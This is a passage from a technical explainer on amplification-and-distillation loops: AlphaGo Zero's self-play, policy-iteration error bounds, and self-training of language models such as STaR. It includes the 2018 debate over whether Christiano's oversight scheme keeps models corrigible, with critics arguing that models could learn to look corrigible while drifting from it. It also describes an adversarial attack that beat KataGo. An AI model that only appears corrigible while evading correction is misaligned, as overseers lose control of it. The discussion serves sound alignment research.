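The scheme can't work at all in some situations. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with good answers have no way to agree, they can't tell which answer is bad and the failure rate stays at 1%. Long tasks are also difficult because choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that perhaps only that copy understands. If that copy fails later, the others cannot take over, so the copies would need to agree on a shared plan as well as an action. The scheme also assumes that the copies are about equally able, since a much cleverer bad copy could steer the discussion.

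### An analogy from unreliable circuits

The table of failure rates assumed that distillation adds no errors. John von Neumann's 1952 work on circuits built from faulty parts offers an analogy for when it does. A majority gate takes three input bits, each wrong with probability a, and outputs the value that at least two of them share, but with probability ε it outputs the opposite. This noise, ε, stands for the error that distillation adds in each round. Because a gate handles a single bit and a trained network does not, the comparison shows the form of the problem but can't supply thresholds for real systems.

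The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, adds up the two cases:

**new error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³)**

This is a map of the kind used in the previous section, and a = 1/2, where the bit carries no information, is always a fixed point. The slope there is 1.5(1 − 2ε). If it exceeds 1, errors move away from 1/2 towards a lower fixed point, and this happens exactly when ε is below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, the output of the gate is always less reliable than its inputs, for any a below 1/2. Starting from an input error of 30%, successive layers of gates give:

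| Gate noise ε | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.4% | 18.5% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 27.3% | 24.6% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 33.0% | 35.3% | 37.1% | 38.7% | 50% |

The error never falls below ε, because voting cannot correct errors introduced after the vote. If distillation is the last step of a round, its errors remain in the resulting model, and voting inside the amplifier only keeps earlier errors from adding to them.

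Larger votes tolerate more noise. By Sun's formula, the threshold is about 23% for five inputs and 30% for nine, though the floor remains at ε or above. Keeping one bit intact is also easier than computing with it. According to *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003), von Neumann's proof that reliable computation is possible covered only noise below 0.73%. In 1991, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits of three-input gates.

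All of these results assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for three copies of one network trained on the same data. Suppose that with probability ρ the three inputs are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. The formula becomes

**new error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(ρa + (1 − ρ)(3a² − 2a³))**

The slope at 1/2 drops to (1 − 2ε)(1.5 − 0.5ρ), which lowers the tolerable noise from 16.7% for independent errors to 10% at ρ = 0.5 and 2.4% at ρ = 0.9. If the copies always err together, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

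The relative increase is even larger at small error rates, because the new term ρa shrinks in proportion to a, while 3a² shrinks with its square. With a noiseless vote, an input error of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the result is wrong 0.13% of the time instead of 0.03%. When the system with ten calls uses this vote, each round multiplies small failure rates by about 10ρ. If more than a tenth of the errors are shared, the failure rate therefore grows, no matter how low it started.

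Voting does harm on questions that the network usually gets wrong. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. Averages can hide this, since a model with a 1% error rate may be failing on the same 1% of questions every time. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. The goal is to make it harder in each round to find an input that reliably causes failure. He proposed cutting every input into small pieces so that no copy sees the whole of it, but later added that this approach could not work on its own.

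### Objections about errors that survive each round

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he listed errors that amplification makes worse among the possible dealbreakers. A winning entry by Eric Langlois argued that even if no single copy can be corrupted by the small piece of input it sees, the copies together can act as a general-purpose computer. A hostile input might then make that computer run any program the attacker chooses.

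Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to both steps of the loop. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. But he argued that exact imitation is harder than superior performance, just as it is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from a historical master's than to build one that beats him. Any feasible system will therefore imitate imperfectly, and the next round will train an imperfect imitation of a group of imperfect imitations. Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that good intentions survive both steps.

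Whether an imperfect imitation is safe depends on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky thinks an imitation exactly like the person but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. But one that merely looks right to a human judge could contain anything the judge can't detect. This distinction also matters for the gate analogy, where ε measures how often errors occur but not how bad they are.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan didn't rely on it. He expected the imitations to make many mistakes, and aimed to arrange the training so that lower ability would not lead to bad intentions. A stronger overseer would inspect each new model's reasoning, and separate methods would be used to make the models reliable enough to prevent rare disasters. The plan therefore depended on oversight and reliability, both of which he acknowledged were unsolved problems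 at the time. He said that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that the approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky also imagined a Go network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 iterations, continue from there, and repeat. If the original network stops improving after some number of iterations, this loop stops improving too, because it gets no outside signal of whether a move is good. Wu and colleagues describe the same kind of limit for repeated revision. Christiano accepted the comparison and agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He rejected the conclusion because he believed that people who think for long enough arrive at good enough answers.

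Yudkowsky's main objection was that, in the amplification step, a group of well-meaning agents need not act well as a whole. He asked how agents who know arithmetic and can just about learn algebra in a day could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that rests on calculus. If they only follow rules that encode the reasoning, they won't understand the result, so their good intentions can't guide it. Christiano had already raised the same difficulty with his example of the general relativity textbook. He replied that experiments on simpler tasks should settle how far people can divide up intellectual work.

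A commenter on *Prize for probable problems*, lucarade, granted that reliability amplification works but argued that the loop still fails. A group of copies can vote down an error only if the good copies recognise it. An error that none of them recognises passes into thousands of copies in the next round, appears there in many forms, and enters the training data again. In the modified gate formula, these errors have ρ = 1.

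Lucarade thought that such errors were likely because the model learns from what the person does, without access to the memories and reasons behind it. Christiano wanted the model to be corrigible, meaning that it tries to help its operators and keep them in control. Lucarade argued that the model would learn to behave this way in the training situations without acquiring the concept of corrigibility. Each generation would then check itself against a slightly altered standard, resulting in a random walk in very small steps. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) also describes a random walk and attributes it to the imperfect local criteria that define each step.

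If the steps are random and independent, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps end about 100 step lengths away. With a consistent bias, they would end 10,000 step lengths away. But neither critique estimates the size of a step, and the same kind of person takes part in every round and can correct any visible drift. The argument therefore shows that voting is not sufficient, but it doesn't show that the loop must fail.

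According to lucarade, Christiano saw the missing memories as a general problem of learning, not one specific to his scheme. In the same discussion, he told other critics that wrong guesses about what people want are tolerable if the model treats them as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He admitted that undesirable features could be amplified. He was also unsure whether corrigibility is easy enough to learn, and even less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations.

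### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five artificial problems, each with questions about a large table of facts. In place of a person, they used a short program, H, that splits a question into easier ones and combines the answers. Since H was fixed and known to be correct, the experiments could show whether training was stable when the model learned only from a system that included the model itself.

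| Task | How H splits a question | Uses of H |
|---|---|---|
| Where an element of a shuffled list ends up after k shuffles | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| The value of a variable defined through other variables | Ask for the values of the variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
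| The distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| The label of the group that a point belongs to | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

Four processes ran in parallel. H answered questions with the help of the model, X. A second network learned to imitate H from records of this work. This second network, working with X, answered many more questions, and X learned to give the final answers directly. X started out answering at random, so at first it could learn only the questions that H could answer without help. X's answers to those questions then helped to solve slightly harder ones, which X learned in turn, and so on.

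For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, taking at most modestly more training steps than direct training and about twice the computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used none and relied on the thousands of demonstrations of H in the table. Both methods needed a curriculum that began with small problems and moved on to larger ones. Amplification moved on once X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

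The researchers tracked accuracy at each level of difficulty on the shuffling task. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. If X is right 95% of the time, two independent calls are both right only about 90% of the time. Christiano had predicted this loss of reliability, but here it was temporary because X kept training on the easier questions while it learned the harder ones.

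The tasks made this recovery easier than it would be elsewhere. When H asked for a basic fact, such as whether two points are connected, it always received the correct answer. On the distance task, H tested proposed steps against these facts and returned a question mark if the replies were inconsistent. Such checks make the hidden errors that lucarade described less likely. The tasks also needed at most five levels of halving, since the largest number of shuffles was 63, and no further gain was possible at the top level.

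Christiano and colleagues stated that their results did not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy way in which they would do it. They also expected many applications to train X by reinforcement learning, with the amplified system supplying the reward, but they tested only imitation. In their experiments, they could choose in advance a set of training questions that included every subquestion H would ask. In a realistic setting the designer would have to construct such a set, because a model that has not been trained on the subquestions can't help answer the larger question they belong to.

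## Why did search-and-learning loops work in board games, and where did they stop?

In a board game, the subquestions in a search are about positions in the same game, so a network that learns to play also learns to guide the search. The rules also determine who won, which gives the loop an outside standard that iterated amplification lacks.

### One round of AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as a single neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for every move, and the value output predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

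A round starts with 25,000 games of the program against itself. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of a Monte Carlo tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation begins at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

**score = Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N)**

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. In the full formula, U also grows with the total number of visits, so the search keeps returning to moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages along the path.

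Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 10%. The first simulations mostly try A, because its U is larger. If A leads to poor positions and B to good ones, the Q values shift later simulations to B, which might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. The search has then raised B's probability from 10% to 75%, and training pushes the network to give B 75% without any search.

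The value output learns from the final result instead. Every position in a game gets the label z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

**(z − v)² − Σ π log p**

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here v is the predicted result, π stands for the visit shares and p for the network's move probabilities. The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second when its probabilities differ from the visit shares.

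Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far, both using search. It takes over generating training games only if it wins more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass by luck about 2% of the time. If distillation goes badly in one round, this test keeps the resulting network from generating the next round's data. Anthony and colleagues left the test out of their Hex loop to save computation, and found that they didn't need it.

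### Why the game result matters

The search relies on the network's own estimates, so the visit shares contain the network's errors. If the network overrates a kind of position, the search steers towards it and the next network learns to play for it. But the program then loses games from those positions, and the label z, which records the game result, lowers the estimate.

When value estimates are trained mainly on their own outputs, a loop can keep choosing the worse policy. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and a value estimate that has only one adjustable number, θ. The estimate is θ for the first state and 2θ for the second. The first state actually gives more reward, but as long as θ is positive, the loop rates the second higher and chooses the worse policy in every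 round.

To update θ, the loop adds the real rewards over m steps to its own estimate of all later rewards. Each round multiplies θ by at least 1.2 × γᵐ, where γ is the discount factor (a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one). With γ = 0.9 and one real step, the factor is 1.08, so the estimate grows without limit while the real rewards stay the same. With two real steps, the factor is 0.97 and the growth stops, but the loop still rates the wrong state higher.

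AlphaGo Zero plays each game to the end unless it resigns, so only the labels from resigned games depend on an estimate. To check the resignations, Silver and colleagues had the program play 10% of its games without resigning, and set the resignation threshold so that it would give up fewer than 5% of the games it could have won.

The result of a game is still an imperfect label. The side that wins when the current program plays itself may not be the side that would win with perfect play, and the same result labels every position in the game.

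### What the loops achieved

Anthony and colleagues started their Hex loop from the network that had learned to imitate a plain tree search. In one version, each of three rounds collected 243,000 new moves from the search. Another version updated the network after every 24,300 moves and trained it on the most recent 243,000. The second version did much better with the same computation because the search could use each improvement sooner. Over five runs, the networks improved in every round, and the results varied little between runs.

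The network's strength also depended on what it copied from the search. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the search's chosen move and another on its visit shares. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.) The visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training on them puts more weight on decisions where a wrong move is much worse than the best one.

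The researchers later added a value output to their Hex program and collected another 7.4 million moves. The resulting program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when each used 10,000 search iterations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. MoHex programs had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. The training curves had not flattened when the experiment ended.

AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much computation, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. Starting from random play, a first version trained for three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, with these results:

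| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, trained partly on human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network is almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Distillation therefore put a great deal of playing strength into the network. Using the same network to guide a search adds 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, that gives the version with search odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the network alone, although this extrapolates far beyond what matches could measure.

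AlphaGo Zero therefore finished far from the ideal fixed point, where search would add nothing. One likely reason is that a network with a fixed number of layers can't work through every line of play that 1,600 simulations can follow. Ladders, for example, are forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn them early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A longer run might also have closed some of the gap.

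The loop could keep improving despite this gap because each round only had to make the next search stronger. In Hex, each network without search was weaker than the search it had just been trained to imitate, but later networks without search still comfortably beat searches from earlier in training.

### How much can errors cost?

AlphaGo Zero is an approximate form of policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between estimating the value of a policy and improving the policy by choosing the moves with the highest estimated value. If both steps are exact and cover every situation, the method ends at an optimal policy. A standard bound limits the damage when they are not exact:

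**long-run shortfall ≤ (δ + 2γε)/(1 − γ)²**

The shortfall is the largest difference in value, across all situations, between the best possible policy and the loop's policy. The evaluation error ε is the largest possible error in a value estimate. The improvement error δ is the most value the new policy can lose by not choosing the best-looking action, whether the search missed it or the network copied it badly.

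The term 2γε arises because the estimate can be ε too high for a bad action and ε too low for a good one, so the bad action looks equal when it is 2γε worse. If the policy repeats such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to (δ + 2γε)/(1 − γ). The other factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the repetition of rounds:

**next shortfall ≤ γ × shortfall + (δ + 2γε)/(1 − γ)**

If γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. If both errors are 0.01, each round adds at most 0.28 to the shortfall, which settles at or below 2.8. Errors of 0.1% of the largest total can therefore lead to a shortfall of up to 28% of it. With γ = 0.99, the largest total is 100 and the bound is 298, which is more than any possible shortfall. AlphaGo Zero doesn't discount rewards, so γ = 1 and the bound is infinite.

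The bound is loose in most cases because it assumes the largest error everywhere, in the most harmful direction and in every round. According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), experiments often do better than the bound suggests, and a few rounds can bring most of the improvement. The policy may then keep changing within a band of near-optimal performance instead of settling. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) shows that if the policy settles, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) can disappear, which makes the bound about ten times smaller in the example. But no general proof can remove that factor for ordinary policy iteration, because the loop reaches the bound in an artificial problem described in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

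### What deeper lookahead changes

The standard bound assumes that the policy looks one step ahead. Winnicki and colleagues give a version for a policy that looks H steps ahead before it uses the value estimate:

**long-run shortfall ≤ (δ + 2γᴴε)/((1 − γ)(1 − γᴴ))**

An error in the estimate now lies H steps away, so it counts only γᴴ as much. With the same numbers as before, the bound falls quickly:

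| Steps of lookahead | Part due to evaluation error | Part due to improvement error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Deep lookahead almost removes the evaluation error but leaves the improvement error. The table also holds δ constant, which is optimistic because a search 20 moves deep in Go has to skip most lines, and what it skips counts towards δ.

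Lookahead can also make convergence provable. In *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Winnicki and Srikant (2023) analyze a loop that, like AlphaGo Zero, learns values from sampled runs of its current policy. They prove that it reaches the optimal values if the lookahead is deep enough and every state has some chance of being the starting point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and long runs, the proof requires a complete lookahead of 30 steps. AlphaGo Zero meets neither requirement, because its search is selective and its games all start from the empty board. The theorem covers single-player problems with a separate stored value for every state, so it supports the general idea of combining search with sampled results but doesn't explain the success in Go.

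### Why a small search can make the policy worse

The amplification step can fail when the search is too small. Suppose a network gives three moves probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, and only the third wins. Without search, a network that picks moves with these probabilities wins 20% of the time. Two simulations would try the first two moves once each, so the visit shares would be 50%, 50% and 0%. A network trained to match those shares exactly would never play the winning move.

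*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives three reasons why visit counts make poor training targets when the search is small. They can't raise the probability of a move the search never tries. They can express only coarse probabilities, such as multiples of one quarter when there are four visits. And when the search finds a strong continuation late, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it. The paper proposes computing the target from the estimated values of the moves and the network's probabilities, which works better than visit counts when the search is small.

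*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) changed how the search chooses candidate moves. Gumbel AlphaZero adds random numbers to the network's scores so that the moves with the highest totals form a random sample of different moves, with likely moves appearing more often. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains, the search then divides its simulations among the candidates, drops the weaker ones and repeats until one move remains. Training uses the estimated values of the moves, and the value network fills in for moves the search didn't try.

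In the three-move example, a random sample of two different moves contains the winning one about 47% of the time. If the search recognises the winning move, the amplified policy wins about 47% of the time instead of 20%. This condition matters because, according to *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Gumbel AlphaZero guarantees an improvement only if the estimated values of the moves are accurate. The method improves how the search uses its information but can't correct a wrong value estimate.

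Danihelka and colleagues matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari games, and did much better than earlier methods when they used few simulations. Larger searches still help, particularly where the program has to look far ahead. *MiniZero* (2023) therefore proposes gradually increasing the number of simulations as training proceeds, without raising the total computation. In its example, the early rounds use 2 simulations and the last ones use 200, with an average of 16 over 300 rounds.

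### Trading training for search

If distillation moves strength from the search into the network, more training should reduce the search needed to play equally well. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off by training about 200 models on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. On the largest board, ten times as much training computation cut the search computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. A program that needed to search 64 positions could then play as well by searching about 4.

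Training happens once, but a program searches at every move, so increasing training compute tenfold reduces total compute only if the program plays enough moves. If the original training used as much compute as searching for a million moves, the break-even point is about 9.6 million moves. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He suggests the difference is smaller than expected because a search has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them.

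The trade-off between training and search holds until the search is down to a single position, leaving only the network. The large gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search was therefore probably not inherent to the method, and more training could have made the network stronger on its own. But Hex on small boards is much simpler than Go, so the ten-to-fifteen ratio may not apply to Go.

Jones's runs also show two ways in which a loop can stop improving. Each run rose from random play and then levelled off, and the best result for a given amount of computation came from switching between networks of different sizes. On boards up to 9 × 9, the best programs stopped improving because they had matched a version of MoHex that plays perfectly. Between random and perfect play, ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computation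 needed for perfect play by about seven.

### A fixed point that isn't perfect play

A loop can also stop improving when better moves exist but its search never finds them. Suppose a player can start with Left, which wins half the time in self-play, or Right, which leads to a position where the player has one winning move. The network gives that move almost no probability and usually plays others that lose, so it estimates the chance of winning after Right at 5%. A small search relies on that estimate and picks Left. Every training game then begins with Left, and the player still wins half of them, so nothing in the network changes.

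This is a fixed point even though the player could win every game with Right. Exact policy iteration would escape it because it improves the policy in every position, including the one after Right. A loop that learns from its own games improves the policy only in positions that the games and their searches reach. AlphaGo Zero counters this by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search and by sampling its first 30 moves in proportion to the visit counts. This variety comes early in the game, so it helps less with positions that arise later.

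Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, address the same weakness by starting some training games from positions the program stored earlier. In Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, this program learned more from the same number of training steps than standard AlphaZero and beat it in direct play. The shorter games reach more late positions and produce more independent results for training the value output.

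### Nim, Chomp and Connect Four

In some games, such as Nim, the value output has almost no signal to learn from. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players always have the same moves available. They take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. You can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play.

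With Nim heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the binary numbers are 011, 101 and 110. Each column contains an even number of ones, so the player to move is losing. Adding one object to the last heap makes it 111, which leaves three ones in the last column and turns the position into a win. Any heap can change the answer, so a network that reads all but one of them correctly still cannot predict who is winning. Early rounds of training therefore have no partly correct rule to learn that later rounds could refine, and until the search can reach the end of the game, it averages the network's guesses.

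In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) report that Zhou and Riis had concluded that programs of this kind may become champions at impartial games without becoming experts, meaning that they beat their opponents but don't learn the rule behind perfect play. Kong and colleagues tested this distinction in Chomp, an impartial game, and in Connect Four. In Chomp, a player takes one square of a rectangular board together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. Exact solvers exist for both games, so every move can be marked as optimal or not.

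The standard loop never played a game without a mistake in Connect Four or on the two rectangular Chomp boards. Kong and colleagues also trained versions in which the network received the solver's best moves as an additional target, with the same search and self-play. The self-play results cover 60 games for each version:

| Game | Training | Optimal moves in self-play | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in random positions |
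|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 | 82.9% |

On both of these Chomp boards, the standard program missed the winning first move in every game. It played reliably well only near the end, when few squares remained. This fits the idea that correct values spread backwards from the end of the game and then stalled. The solver's moves greatly improved play without any change to the search, so the network could represent better play than it had learned from the loop.

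On square Chomp boards, the standard program made the optimal move on every winning turn in the games Kong and colleagues examined. Square boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The loop may have found this method because a network can learn symmetry far more easily than a rule like the one for Nim.

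A perfect record in self-play doesn't establish perfect play everywhere. The best-looking row is the 10 × 11 program trained with the solver's moves, which played all 60 of its own games perfectly but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. The samples of random positions are small, with only 34 to 56 per game.

The standard programs may not have reached a fixed point. Their training losses were still fluctuating, and Kong and colleagues tested only the final networks, so more training or larger searches might have helped. The Connect Four solver they used also scores faster wins higher, so some of the moves counted as mistakes probably only delayed a win. Other mistakes did change the outcome, since the solver's scores switched between winning, drawn and losing during the games.

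### Opponents that self-play never produced

Go programs showed the same weakness at a much higher level of play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program built on AlphaZero's method. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at search settings that make KataGo superhuman. It won through a trick rather than by playing Go well. It let KataGo form a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs without computer help.

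Self-play had given KataGo little reason to learn about such positions, because a normal opponent would not play for them. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Ekwedike and Liu, 2018) proves that a repeated tree-search loop with enough samples and enough search can come close to optimal play, apart from an unavoidable approximation error. The proof rules out KataGo's case by assuming that the training positions cover whatever any sequence of policies could reach. Ordinary self-play covers only the positions that one family of similar players reaches, so an adversary can look for positions outside that set.

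KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but this only partly repaired the weakness, and new adversaries could still exploit it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, and most of the new attacks were again variations on the surrounded ring. Training on the examples seen so far evidently doesn't teach the program the general rule.

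### From game search to a language model

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether the product of such a loop can improve a model outside the game. They trained search-based programs on board games and turned the programs' searches into text for a language model. Each training game began with random legal moves to produce varied positions, and the program then played both sides with 50 simulations per move.

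For each position, the researchers recorded the chosen move, the alternatives, likely replies and the estimated values. They replayed these lines under the rules of the game and discarded any record that failed this check. They turned the rest into written explanations that compare the best move with an alternative and describe what follows. Other exercises covered the position itself, such as which moves are legal or what the board looks like after a move. These test whether the model reads the board correctly, because it could pick a good move for the wrong reason.

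In one form of training, the language model imitates the explanations directly. In another, it writes its own answer, and a frozen copy of the model, given the explanation, supplies the target probabilities for each next word. This second form is self-distillation with the search record as privileged information, and it trains the model on the kind of answer it writes itself.

After training only on games, Qwen3-4B-Base raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%. Its win rate in games left out of training rose from 15% to 45%. Gains varied between language models. The comparison is also with a base model, which might improve through general practice in writing out its reasoning.

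Molfetta and colleagues trained a language model once on data from a fixed game program. The language model never guides the search, so improving it doesn't improve the training data, and the gains can't compound as they did in Go. A repeating loop would require the language model to make the search stronger, and in mathematics it would also require a substitute for the game result.

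## Why do self-training loops in language models usually level off?

In mathematics, a known final answer usually replaces the game result. In each round, a program selects the solutions that reach this answer, and an existing model is fine-tuned, or trained further, on them.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and named expert iteration as their inspiration. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its reasoning before each answer. At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained to answer without reasoning.

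The loop stalls once the model solves no new training problems, because a failed attempt adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with "rationalization", in which they gave the model the correct answer to a problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the answer from the prompt before training. In amplification terms, the answer is privileged information. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, it produced many more correct answers reached by wrong reasoning, so they drew many samples per problem instead.

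Sampling many solutions per problem postpones the leveling off but doesn't prevent it. With 32 samples, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 27% chance of contributing a correct solution to the next round. For a problem it solves once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.3%. The map F, described earlier, relates this shortage of examples to the model's average accuracy. Even with repeated sampling, Singh and colleagues found that gains diminished after a couple of rounds.

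Problems the model never solves can't explain every plateau. Loops also level off on problems the model sometimes gets right, and some loops have no answer key, so the model has to judge its own work.

### The gap between generating and verifying

For loops of this kind, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gain in terms of what the verifier can recognise. Let J be the average quality of a set of answers, here the share that are correct. The verifier gives each answer a weight, for instance 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Then

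**generation-verification gap = J(answers after weighting) − J(all answers)**

If distillation changes the result by at most ε, one round improves the model by at least the gap minus ε.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and when the same model judges them, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers are then right, a gap of 9 points over the full set. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and there would be no improvement to distil, however many answers it wrote.

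Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers to each question and asking for one verdict on each answer. With a yes-or-no verdict after written reasoning, Qwen-1.5-7B had 53.2% accuracy on GSM8K and a gap of 4.1 points, while the half-billion-parameter version had 11.3% accuracy and practically no gap. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.

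Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, yet among the Qwen-2 models only the largest had a useful gap on small puzzles. It solved 8.8% of them, and its verdicts added 17 points. A task that is easy to verify in principle may therefore not help a small model, because the model itself has to be able to verify the answers.

Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The increase in accuracy after the first round overstated the effect for the two smaller models, because part of it came from learning the required answer format.

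The accuracy gap between a model's raw answers and its selected ones can close while many answers are still wrong. Imagine a verifier that accepts right answers 1.5 times as often as wrong ones on three-quarters of the questions, and wrong answers 1.5 times as often as right ones on the rest. With perfect distillation, each round multiplies or divides the odds of a right answer by 1.5. If the model starts at 50% on every question, average accuracy rises to 55%, 59.6% and 63.6% over the first three rounds, and approaches 75%. By then the model almost always gives the kind of answer the verifier favors, which is wrong on a quarter of the questions, so further selection has almost no effect.

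The measurements on Qwen-1.5-7B are consistent with this explanation. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, as it would if rare correct answers were disappearing. When Song and colleagues used the true answers to select training data, pass@k no longer fell for large k. It still fell when they replaced the model's own verdicts with those of the 72-billion-parameter model, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers.

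### How quickly the gap closes

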